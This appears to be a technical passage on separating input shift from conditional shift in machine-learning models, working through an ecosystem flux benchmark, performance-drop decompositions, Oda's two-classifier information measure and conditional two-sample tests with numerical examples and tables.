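Without weights, the RMSE is √(17/4), or 2.06. With weights, it is √(7/5.25), or 1.15, because the cool hour, which most resembles the training data, gets the most weight. If the model's RMSE on held-out training hours is 1.10, its error rises by 87% before reweighting and by 5% after, and the 5% rise is the measure of conditional shift.

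The hot hour has a weight of zero because Fries and colleagues drop test hours with s of 0.9 or more and training hours with s of 0.1 or less. This trimming is meant to restrict the comparison to common support, the region of inputs that occur in both sets. The hot hour had the largest error, which could come from a different relation between heat and evaporation or from poor extrapolation by the model. Reweighting can't distinguish these causes, just as it couldn't help with pictures of 180 cells when the training pictures had at most 150. A small conditional shift measured at the hottest sites therefore describes only the hours that resemble those at cooler towers.

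Large weights also shrink the effective sample size. If 99 test hours have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 99, the effective sample size falls from 100 to about 4. Fries and colleagues clip the weights at their 99th percentile, replacing larger weights with that value. This makes the estimate more stable, but the weighted test inputs no longer exactly match the training inputs.

The trimming rule as stated is also flawed because it removes training hours with s below 0.1 but keeps test hours in the same range, whose weights exceed 9 before clipping. The two errors are therefore averages over somewhat different inputs. The cutoff also depends on the relative sizes of the two sets. With four training hours for every test hour, an s of 0.1 marks inputs that are only 2.25 times as common in training, a ratio too small to indicate a lack of overlap. Trimming both sets to inputs whose density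 ratio p/q lies within fixed limits would solve both problems.

### Conditional shift follows a different order

The table shows how much the RMSE rises from held-out training hours to reweighted test hours. Fries and colleagues repeated the calculation with both sets weighted to a shared distribution, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both.

| Flux | Inputs weighted to match | Later years | Unseen sites | Hottest sites |
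|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evapotranspiration | Training | 14.1% | 7.5% | 21.1% |
| | Shared | 13.5% | 5.8% | 17.3% |
| Carbon uptake | Training | 13.5% | 16.6% | 2.4% |
| | Shared | 12.0% | 11.2% | 8.0% |
| Net carbon exchange | Training | 9.1% | 9.2% | 3.2% |
| | Shared | 7.7% | 4.7% | 7.0% |

Input shift grows from left to right, but conditional shift doesn't grow steadily in any row. The inputs change least in the split for later years, yet the error still rises by 8% to 14%. A tester who monitored only the inputs would have considered that split the safest of the three.

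Fries and colleagues say that the two versions lead to broadly similar conclusions, though part of the result depends on the reference distribution. The splits rank in the same order in both versions only for evapotranspiration. For carbon uptake at the hottest sites, the estimate more than triples, from 2.4% to 8.0%. For net carbon exchange, the hottest sites have less conditional shift than the unseen sites in one version and more in the other.

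The result for net carbon exchange is also surprising. Of the targets, it depends most on processes that the inputs leave out, yet with the shared distribution its error rises the least in every split. This may be because the rise is expressed as a percentage of the training error. Unmeasured processes also vary among the training towers, which makes the training error large, so a given increase is a smaller percentage of it.

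### Dividing a performance drop into three parts

The shared distribution comes from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, whose method Fries and colleagues adapted. Cai and colleagues ask how much of a drop in performance comes from each kind of shift. Let R_P(x) be the model's average loss at input x under the training relation, and R_Q(x) its average loss there under the test relation. P, Q and S below stand for the training, test and shared distributions of inputs. The total change is then a sum of three differences:

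E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The first difference is large if hard inputs seen in training have become more common. The second compares the two relations at the same inputs, so it measures the effect of conditional shift. The third is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training. The shared density is proportional to pq/(p + q), where p is the training density and q is the target density, so it is high only where both are high. Weighting each training example in proportion to q/(p + q) gives this shared density. Because q/(p + q) never exceeds 1, no single example can dominate as it can with the ratio q/p.

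Suppose the model's squared error on the photographs of side streets is 1 in both training and testing, while on the photographs of markets it is 4 in training and 6 in testing.

| | Share of markets | Error on markets | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training inputs, training relation | 0.20 | 4 | 1.60 |
| Shared inputs, training relation | 0.36 | 4 | 2.08 |
| Shared inputs, test relation | 0.36 | 6 | 2.80 |
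| Test inputs, test relation | 0.60 | 6 | 4.00 |

The error rises by 2.40, of which 0.72 (30%) comes from the conditional shift, but this share depends on the reference distribution. With training inputs as the reference, the conditional part is 0.40 (17%). With test inputs it is larger, at 1.20 (50%), because the relation changed in markets, which are more common in the test data. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) also uses test inputs as the reference, then searches for subgroups whose performance falls sharply. All three shares are correct, but a statement such as "most of the drop is conditional shift" is hard to interpret unless the reference is given.

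Cai and colleagues tested their method on shifts they constructed from census data, where the task was to predict whether a person has a job. When the training data contained only people aged 25 or under, the decomposition attributed 17.2 percentage points of the drop in performance to inputs rare or absent in training and almost nothing to conditional shift. When another training set over-represented young people but still included older ones, refitting the model on reweighted data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%.

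The first result depends partly on a convention. The training data included no one over 25, so conditional shift isn't defined for that group, and the method attributes the group's entire loss to input shift. Cai and colleagues note that the decomposition isn't valid if the two sets of inputs don't overlap.

### Soil, schooling and other missing inputs

A shift in an unmeasured variable can appear as a change in P(Y|X). Suppose that, in given weather, wet soil loses 0.3 mm of water an hour and dry soil loses 0.1 mm. If half of the training sites have wet soil, a model that receives only the weather should predict 0.2 mm. If only a tenth of the test sites have wet soil, the right prediction there is 0.12 mm. P(Y|X) has changed, although wet and dry soil each lose water at the same rate as before. If soil moisture were among the inputs, this would be a pure covariate shift.

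According to *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025), if an unmeasured variable influences both the inputs and the output, a change in its distribution can alter P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) at once. Soil could be such a variable, affecting both evaporation and the greenness that satellites record.

Cai and colleagues produced such a shift deliberately by leaving education out of an employment model trained on West Virginia and applying it to Maryland, where people tend to have more schooling. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. The decomposition attributed 6.3 points of the drop to conditional shift, with a standard error of about 1, and 2.1 points to input shift. When they added education to the model, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. The decomposition had suggested that adding a variable would help, though it couldn't identify which one.

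Missing variables may explain why conditional shift is so common in tabular data. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced WhyShift, a benchmark of five datasets on incomes, migration, health insurance, taxi rides and road accidents. It applied the decomposition to 169 pairs of places or periods in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Conditional shift accounted for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of the pairs, though the paper's introduction gives 80%. An expanded version, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised in 2025), covers eight datasets and 172 pairs, and conditional shift is again the most common type.

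In one case, Liu and colleagues trained a model on Californians to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, then applied it to Puerto Rico. Accuracy fell by 10.3 points, with 89% of the drop due to conditional shift. To find where the relation between the inputs and income had changed, they fitted a model to each place and a small decision tree to the difference between the two models' predictions. The tree identified groups including college-educated people in business and education jobs. They suspected that language mattered in such work and added a variable for English proficiency, which reduced the drop to 2.1 points. The same variable made no significant difference when they applied the California model to South Dakota.

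*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) criticises this way of locating the change because errors in the two fitted models accumulate in their difference. The WhyShift percentages also don't carry over directly to regression in general, because the tasks are classification and the pairs come from a few sources, mostly the US census. But the ecosystem data have the same weakness as the WhyShift data, since important causes of the output are missing from the inputs.

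The choice of inputs affects the decomposition even when no input is missing. Cai and colleagues compared two networks that classify land use from satellite images. One was trained in the ordinary way, and the other was trained to learn features that are distributed similarly in training and test images. Accuracy fell by about 7 points for both. When the decomposition used each network's own features as X, it attributed none of the ordinary network's drop to conditional shift, but 5.3 points of the other network's drop. Matching the feature distributions had moved most of the drop from P(X) to P(Y|X) and left its total size about the same.

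### False signs of conditional shift

With exact weights and full overlap, even a badly misspecified model can't create a false conditional shift, because its error at each input gets the same weight on both sides. In practice, the weights are estimates. *KMM-CP* (2026) warns that weights from a classifier are sensitive to how well its probabilities are calibrated and vary widely when the two sets barely overlap.

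In this version of the photograph example, the squared error is 1 on side streets and 4 on markets in both sets, so P(Y|X) hasn't changed. In an evenly mixed pool, the correct values of s are 0.75 for markets and 0.33 for side streets. If the classifier is underconfident and gives values halfway between these and 0.5, the weights are 0.6 and 1.4 instead of 0.33 and 2. The reweighted test error is then 2.17 instead of 1.60, and the RMSE appears to rise by 17%, about as much as the larger figures in the benchmark.

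Bad weights do no harm if the model's error is the same at every input. A misspecified model is vulnerable to bad weights because its errors usually differ between inputs. For training, *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly notes that the classical guarantee that a fitted regression stays accurate under covariate shift assumes the model can represent the true relation. But a well-specified model's errors can also differ between inputs. For example, carbon uptake is far easier to predict at night, when plants don't photosynthesise, than at noon.

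Familiarity with individual towers could also inflate the figures. If the held-out training hours come from towers used to fit the model, it can use what it learned about those towers, which it cannot do at new ones. The standard deviations across ten random splits of the data are all below one percentage point, which suggests that Fries and colleagues split the data by hour rather than by tower. The unseen sites were drawn at random, so they should not differ systematically from the training towers in P(X) or P(Y|X). Yet the error still rises by 7.5% to 16.6% after weighting to the training inputs. Much of that rise probably comes from the move to unfamiliar towers, or from chance in which 40 were drawn. Measuring the training error on whole towers left out of fitting would give a fairer baseline.

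Real conditional shifts can go unnoticed as well. If the model predicts the training mean exactly, the reweighted squared error changes by:

average change in noise variance + average of (test mean − training mean)²

Suppose a model predicts 3X for data from Y = 3X + ε, and then every output rises by 0.5 while the noise variance falls from 1 to 0.75. The model's expected squared error is still 1 (0.75 + 0.25), although P(Y|X) has changed at every input. A method that compares distributions instead of errors, such as the pair of classifiers in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026), can in principle detect this change.

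*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) proposes a test that compares the whole distribution of a model's errors on the two sets, after reweighting. A significant difference means that P(Y|X) has changed or the weights are wrong, but the test does not show which. Finding no difference does not confirm that P(Y|X) is unchanged or that the weights are right, because some changes in P(Y|X) leave the distribution of errors unchanged. The same caution applies to the percentages for the towers.

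### Which models cope with the shifts

Fries and colleagues compared seven ways of predicting the fluxes. Three are simple or standard models: a constant, linear regression and a plain neural network. The fourth is XGBoost, a gradient-boosted tree method already used for global flux estimates. The other three are neural networks trained with methods meant to help under shift. CORAL and the MMD network make the features of different training sites more alike, and Group DRO concentrates training on the group with the largest training loss.

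They compute the RMSE at each test tower (or for each year at a tower, in the later-years split), then report the median and the 90th percentile. With 40 towers, the 90th percentile is roughly the error at the fourth or fifth worst tower. The table gives results for evapotranspiration, in hundredths of a millimetre per hour.

| Model | Later years, median hourly | Unseen sites, median hourly | Hottest sites, median hourly | Hottest sites, 90th percentile, hourly | Hottest sites, 90th percentile, weekly |
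|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 4.0 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 8.4 | 4.4 |
| Plain network | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| CORAL | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| Group DRO | 3.9 | 4.7 | 6.5 | 10 | 7.3 |
| Linear regression | 6.0 | 6.1 | 7.5 | 10 | 4.8 |
| MMD network | 9.3 | 6.6 | 8.8 | 14 | 5.7 |
| Constant | 9.3 | 9.5 | 11 | 16 | 6.6 |

The first four models have almost the same median hourly error for later years and unseen sites. Their errors differ more at the hottest sites, especially at the worst towers and over longer periods. Group DRO ties for the best median at unseen sites, but its weekly error at the worst hot towers is larger than that of a constant prediction.

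Weekly averages reveal consistent errors because random ones tend to cancel out. If hourly errors of 10 were independent, averaging over the 168 hours of a week would reduce them to about 0.8. Group DRO's error falls only from 10 to 7.3, so at some hot towers it must predict too much or too little for days at a time. For estimating a region's yearly water loss, these persistent errors matter more than the hourly median.

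All the models predict differences between years poorly. At unseen sites, their 90th-percentile error for year-to-year variation ranges from 0.84 to 0.94, compared with 0.92 for the constant, which predicts no variation. A model can predict the daily and seasonal cycles well and still be of little use for identifying an unusually dry year.

The best median hourly error rises with the input shift across the three splits, from 3.9 to 4.7 to 5.6. But the constant's error also rises, from 9.3 to 9.5 to 11, which suggests that fluxes at the hottest sites are harder to predict to begin with. The best model's error is 42%, 49% and 51% of the constant's, so by this measure the hottest sites are barely harder than the unseen ones.

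Knowing the type of shift hasn't yet helped much in choosing a method. Fries and colleagues note that the MMD network, which is designed for input shift, does poorly on evapotranspiration at unseen sites, where input shift dominates. This is weak evidence against the approach, because the network does no better than predicting a constant even for later years, where the inputs hardly change. It probably didn't train well on evapotranspiration. On carbon uptake for later years, the network ties for the lowest median hourly error, at 2.3 micromoles of carbon dioxide per square metre per second, compared with 6.2 for the constant.

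## Two classifiers that separate a change of inputs from a change of mechanism

Fries and colleagues measured conditional shift through the errors of a frozen model, but those errors can stay the same on average even when P(Y|X) changes. In *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, Kentaro Oda compares the two datasets without a regression model.

The method pools equal numbers of examples from both datasets and records in a variable Z which dataset each example came from. One classifier is trained to predict Z from the input x, like the domain classifier in the ecosystem benchmark. A second is trained to predict Z from both x and the output y. If the second has a lower average log loss on held-out examples, the outputs contain information about the origin that the inputs lack. With ideal classifiers, this is possible only if P(Y|X) differs between the datasets.

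### Dividing the information in two

The entropy H(Z) measures the uncertainty about an example's origin before anyone looks at it. With equal numbers from each dataset, it is ln 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(Z; X) = H(Z) − H(Z|X)

I(Z; Y|X) = H(Z|X) − H(Z|X, Y)

Adding the two lines cancels H(Z|X) and leaves H(Z) − H(Z|X, Y), the information that input and output give together. This is the chain rule:

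I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y|X)

The input term, I(Z; X), measures how well the inputs alone identify the dataset. The conditional term, I(Z; Y|X), measures how much the output improves that identification once the input is known. Oda calls the conditional term the conditional Jensen-Shannon discrepancy because at each input it equals a Jensen-Shannon divergence. This divergence is the entropy of a mixture of the two conditional distributions minus the weighted average of their entropies.

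No classifier can have an expected log loss below the entropy of what it predicts, and the best possible classifier reaches it. The estimates are therefore:

input term ≈ ln 2 − loss of first classifier

conditional term ≈ loss of first classifier − loss of second classifier

Take the photographs of markets and side streets, and let the probability that a market has 12 people fall from 0.9 to 0.5. The share of markets stays the same, so the first classifier can only guess, and its loss is 0.693. The second can do better at markets, because a market with 2 people is now five times as likely to come from the test data as from the training data. Its loss there is 0.591. A saving of 0.102 on a fifth of the photographs gives a conditional term of 0.020. The same calculation for the other two shifts gives:

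| Shift in the photographs | Input term | Conditional term |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.086 | 0 |
| Label shift | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Conditional shift | 0 | 0.020 |

### When the conditional term is zero, and when it is largest

Under pure covariate shift, the conditional term is exactly zero, however far the inputs have moved. Both datasets have the same P(Y|X), so the distribution of y at a given x doesn't depend on Z, and y doesn't help predict Z once x is known.

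The reverse holds only for inputs that occur in both datasets. If an input occurs in only one, x alone identifies the dataset, so y adds no information, even if the relation between x and y is completely different there.

Oda proves that when labels are deterministic and the inputs are unchanged, the conditional term equals ln 2 times the share of inputs on which the two labelling rules disagree. On those inputs y identifies the dataset, which removes the full ln 2 of uncertainty, while on the rest y is uninformative. If the rules disagree on 30% of inputs, the term is 0.3 · 0.693 = 0.208.

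Strong input shift hides conditional shift, because the two terms together can't exceed the total uncertainty about Z:

I(Z; Y|X) ≤ ln 2 − I(Z; X)

On the line Y = 3X + ε, raising the mean of the inputs by 2 gives an input term of 0.34 and limits the conditional term to 0.36. Raising the mean by 4 gives an input term of 0.63 and limits the conditional term to 0.06, so the conditional term would be only 0.06 even if every output also rose by 100. With no input shift, raising every output by 1 gives a conditional term of 0.11.

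Conditional terms are therefore hard to compare when they come from a sweep that also shifts the inputs. The square root of the average divergence is a true distance between mechanisms when the reference distribution of inputs is fixed, but not when each pair of datasets uses its own pooled inputs. With pooled inputs, Oda found that going directly from A to C was longer than going through B in 11% of 300 random triples (A, B, C).

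### Retrain, keep or collect

*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026), a companion paper, uses the two terms to monitor a stream of labelled data. A large conditional term means "real" drift, which calls for retraining. A large input term alone means "virtual" drift. If the input term exceeds 90% of ln 2, about 0.62, the verdict is "incomparable", because a small conditional term is then no evidence that the mechanism is unchanged. Shifting the straight line's inputs by 4 would just cross that limit.

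Distinguishing a change of inputs from a change of mechanism can reduce the number of labels needed. In one simulated stream where the labelling rule changed, retraining raised accuracy from 0.604 to 0.862. In a stream where only the inputs shifted, retraining used 2,000 labels but raised accuracy only from 0.894 to 0.896.

But a deployed model can perform badly even when the drift is "virtual". The two terms don't involve a model, so the conditional term would be zero even for the covariate shift that hurt the model with wrong predictions for markets. Testers need to check the model's errors as well as the monitor, or they could keep a faulty model.

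### Ten measures on 202 pairs of datasets

Oda tested the separation on two-dimensional synthetic data, varying the two kinds of change independently. One setting moves the two sets of inputs apart, and the other rotates the rule that assigns the labels. Each estimated term changed only with its own setting. This can hold only while the inputs overlap reasonably well, because the bound eventually forces the conditional term down as they move apart.

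The larger comparison covers 202 pairs of datasets, built from synthetic data and two public classification datasets on electricity prices and forest cover. In some pairs Oda changed only the inputs, and in others he changed only the mechanism, by replacing each class with another in part of the input space. The score is the AUC, the probability that a measure ranks a random pair with a changed mechanism above a random pair with changed inputs, and guessing gives 0.5.

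| Measure | AUC |
|---|---|
| Two classifiers | 1.00 |
| Nearest-neighbour estimate of the conditional term | 1.00 |
| Classifier test with locally shuffled labels | 0.90 |
| Five measures based on trained predictors | 0.78 to 0.82 |
| Two distances between inputs, including the MMD | 0.00 |

An AUC of zero means that the input distances ranked every pair in the wrong order. This was inevitable because the distances don't use the labels and so respond only to changes in the inputs.

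The nearest-neighbour method ties for first place because, as Oda acknowledges, it estimates the same quantity as the two classifiers. It finds examples with similar inputs and checks how much their labels help predict which dataset they came from. The methods differed when Oda kept two informative inputs and added irrelevant ones. With 6,000 examples per dataset, the nearest-neighbour method scored 1.00 up to 32 dimensions, fell to 0.72 at 64 and was no better than chance from 256. The two classifiers scored 1.00 up to 128 dimensions when both were random forests, and still did so at 256 with gradient-boosted trees.

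More data let the classifiers handle more dimensions but did not raise the limit for the nearest-neighbour version. With 12,000 examples per dataset, boosted trees had an AUC of 1.00 even at 512 dimensions, while the nearest-neighbour version was still unreliable above 64. The same problem could affect nearest-neighbour searches among CLIP vectors, but this result may overstate it, because the entries of an image vector are related to one another and real images probably vary in far fewer than 512 independent directions.

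### Why swapping models raises false alarms

One of the weaker measures comes from Sun, Zhang and Watkins (2025), in *Quantifying Data Similarity Using Cross Learning*. They train one model on each dataset, swap the models, and average the increase in error:

score = ½ (error of model B on A − error of model A on A) + ½ (error of model A on B − error of model B on B)

For regression, the errors are squared errors. With ideal models, a pure covariate shift would give a score of zero, because the best prediction at each input is the same in both datasets. Real models learn the relation only where they have data, and the swap tests them elsewhere. In Oda's two-dimensional example, where the mechanism did not change, the score rose from 0.001 to 0.051 and then to 0.346 as the inputs moved apart, while the estimated conditional term stayed within 0.002 of zero.

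The same thing happens in regression. Suppose Y = X² plus noise in both datasets, and we fit a straight line to each. The best line is y = 1 for the dataset whose inputs follow N(0, 1), and y = 2x for the one whose inputs follow N(1, 1). Using each line on the other dataset raises the squared error by 5, so the score is 5. If we instead keep the inputs the same and add 2 to every output, the score is 4. The harmless change of inputs therefore scores higher than the real change of mechanism.

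Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Machine-Learning-Assisted Comparison of Regression Functions*, build a formal test on the same swap. They use the model fitted to one dataset to predict two examples from the other, multiply the two errors, and weight the product by how similar the two inputs are. If the datasets' average outputs differ in some region of the inputs, errors there tend to share a sign, which makes their products positive. The test is valid only if each model is accurate on the other dataset's inputs and becomes more accurate as the samples grow. Straight lines fitted to a curve violate that condition no matter how much data there is.

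Two classifiers avoid the extrapolation but can raise false alarms of their own. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the amounts by which the two classifiers' losses exceed the lowest possible. The estimate then tends to:

conditional term + ε₁ − ε₂

A false alarm can only come from ε₁, the weakness of the classifier that uses only x, and a missed change can only come from ε₂. Oda built a case in which the two sets of inputs differed only in spread, which a linear classifier can't detect from x, while y tracked x². The second classifier used y to recover the input shift that the first had missed, and the estimate was 0.024 when the true value was zero. With boosted trees, the estimate was −0.003. The curve Y = X² with test inputs that are less spread out would be such a case, so a tester working on regression should give the first classifier plenty of flexibility.

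### Continuous outputs: detectable or large?

Oda's theory assumes a finite set of labels, and all the experiments use class labels. The chain rule and the result for covariate shift also hold for continuous outputs, since neither depends on whether Y is discrete or continuous. It is untested whether the estimates are as good for continuous outputs.

The second classifier would have more to learn. To tell Y = 3X + ε from the reversed line Y = −3X + ε, it must learn that the log-odds of a point coming from the first line are 6xy. A classifier that is linear in x and y can't represent this product and would score zero. The true conditional term is about 0.50, so a flexible classifier should detect this shift easily.

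A harder problem is what the number means. Suppose every output rises by d, the noise has standard deviation σ, and the inputs stay the same. With r = d/σ, the conditional term is:

I(Z; Y|X) = ln 2 − E[ ln(1 + e^(−L)) ], where L follows N(r²/2, r²)

| Shift, in standard deviations of the noise | Conditional term | Share of maximum | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 4% | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 16% | 0.5 |
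| 2 | 0.34 | 49% | 2 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 91% | 8 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 100% | 32 |

Adding 2 to every label with unit noise thus gives 0.34 nats, about half the maximum of 0.69. The conditional term measures how easily one could detect the change from a single example, not how large the change is, so only the ratio of shift to noise matters. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, a shift of 0.08 gives almost the full 0.69. With no noise, any nonzero shift gives the maximum.

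The same applies to counts. If each photograph nearly determines the number of people in it, a new rule that adds one person to every label scores close to ln 2, and so does one that adds ten. This hardly matters in classification, where one wrong class is often as bad as another, but in regression an error of ten people is usually worse than an error of one.

KL divergence also depends only on the ratio of the shift to the noise, though it doesn't level off as the shift grows. By default, the kernel distance behind the CCE instead compares the shift with the spread of all the outputs. On the straight line, it is 0.53 for the shift of 2 with unit noise and about 0.03 for the shift of 0.08 with tiny noise, whereas the conditional term is larger for the second shift.

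Rounding the outputs would make the score partly reflect the size of the shift. Suppose the outputs are noiseless and spread smoothly, and a tester rounds them to whole units. A shift of 0.08 then changes the rounded value for about 8% of inputs, and Oda's formula for deterministic labels gives a score of 0.08 · ln 2, or 0.055. The score grows in proportion to the shift and reaches its maximum when the shift is one unit. The tester has to choose the unit, and so decide how large a change matters. With or without rounding, it would also be useful to report the average difference between the two conditional means, in the units of the output.

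### Tests that already work on regression data

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 compare conditional distributions of continuous outputs, but they return a p-value rather than a division into two terms. The nearest-neighbour test of Chatterjee and colleagues is unsuitable here because it needs both outputs at the same inputs. This is easy to arrange when one output comes from a model, but not when the data come from two forests.

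Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models*, train a generator on each dataset that produces random outputs for a given input. They feed each generator the other dataset's inputs and compare the results with the outputs observed there. *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* trains a classifier to predict which dataset a data point came from, and a single network on both datasets combined to turn random noise into outputs. The test checks whether the classifier's errors are unrelated to the network's, as they are if P(Y|X) is the same in both datasets.

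The table gives results from that paper for five inputs and one output, with 2,000 examples per dataset and different input distributions. The first four columns use a linear relation with unit noise, and the last column uses a similar relation in which the noise doubles. Each entry is the percentage of 500 simulations in which a test found a difference at the 5% level.

| Test | No change | Outputs +0.2 | Outputs +0.5 | Outputs +0.8 | Noise doubled |
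|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier and pooled model | 5.2 | 64.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gao and colleagues, diffusion generator | 7.2 | 12.0 | 70.2 | 95.8 | 55.4 |
| Gao and colleagues, mixture generator | 5.2 | 7.4 | 70.6 | 96.0 | 30.6 |
| Earlier test with linear classifiers | 5.2 | 45.2 | 98.0 | 100 | 6.4 |

The linear test does well when the outputs shift but fails when only the noise changes, because a change in variance shows up in the square of y, which a linear test does not use. Oda's second classifier would also miss this change if it were linear. The ranking also depends on the problem. With 100 inputs and three outputs, the diffusion generator detected doubled noise in every simulation, while the newer test detected it in 57%.

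None of these percentages measures the size of the shift either. With matching inputs, a shift of 0.2 would amount to only about 0.005 nats, or 0.7% of the maximum, and the different inputs in these simulations reduce that further. Yet the best test detects the shift about two times in three, and with enough data it would do so every time.

Gao and colleagues also tried their test on photographs of faces, with age as the output. They kept the ages unchanged and degraded the pictures in steps, then compared 2,000 intact photographs with 2,000 degraded ones, 50 times per step. When they cropped the pictures but kept most of the face, the p-values were spread widely, as they would be if there were no difference. With a tighter crop, more than half of the p-values were still above 0.05. When only the corners of the picture remained, over 75% were below 0.05, and when random noise replaced the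 picture, all were close to zero.

This supports the argument that damaging an image while keeping its label changes P(Y|X). The last step is weaker evidence than it looks, because an image-recognition network turned each picture into 512 numbers, and the numbers for random noise are probably nothing like those for a face. The generators would then have to extrapolate, as the swapped models did. Oda's method would more likely have returned "incomparable".

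A single test result for a whole dataset can also miss a change that affects few inputs. If the relation changes for 1% of inputs, the conditional term can't exceed 0.007 nats when the inputs otherwise match. In *A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test*, Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) instead test each input separately. They fit a curve with a confidence band to each dataset and report a difference wherever the bands don't overlap. In simulations where two relations differed only in a rarely sampled region, this method detected the difference more often than a test with one overall score.
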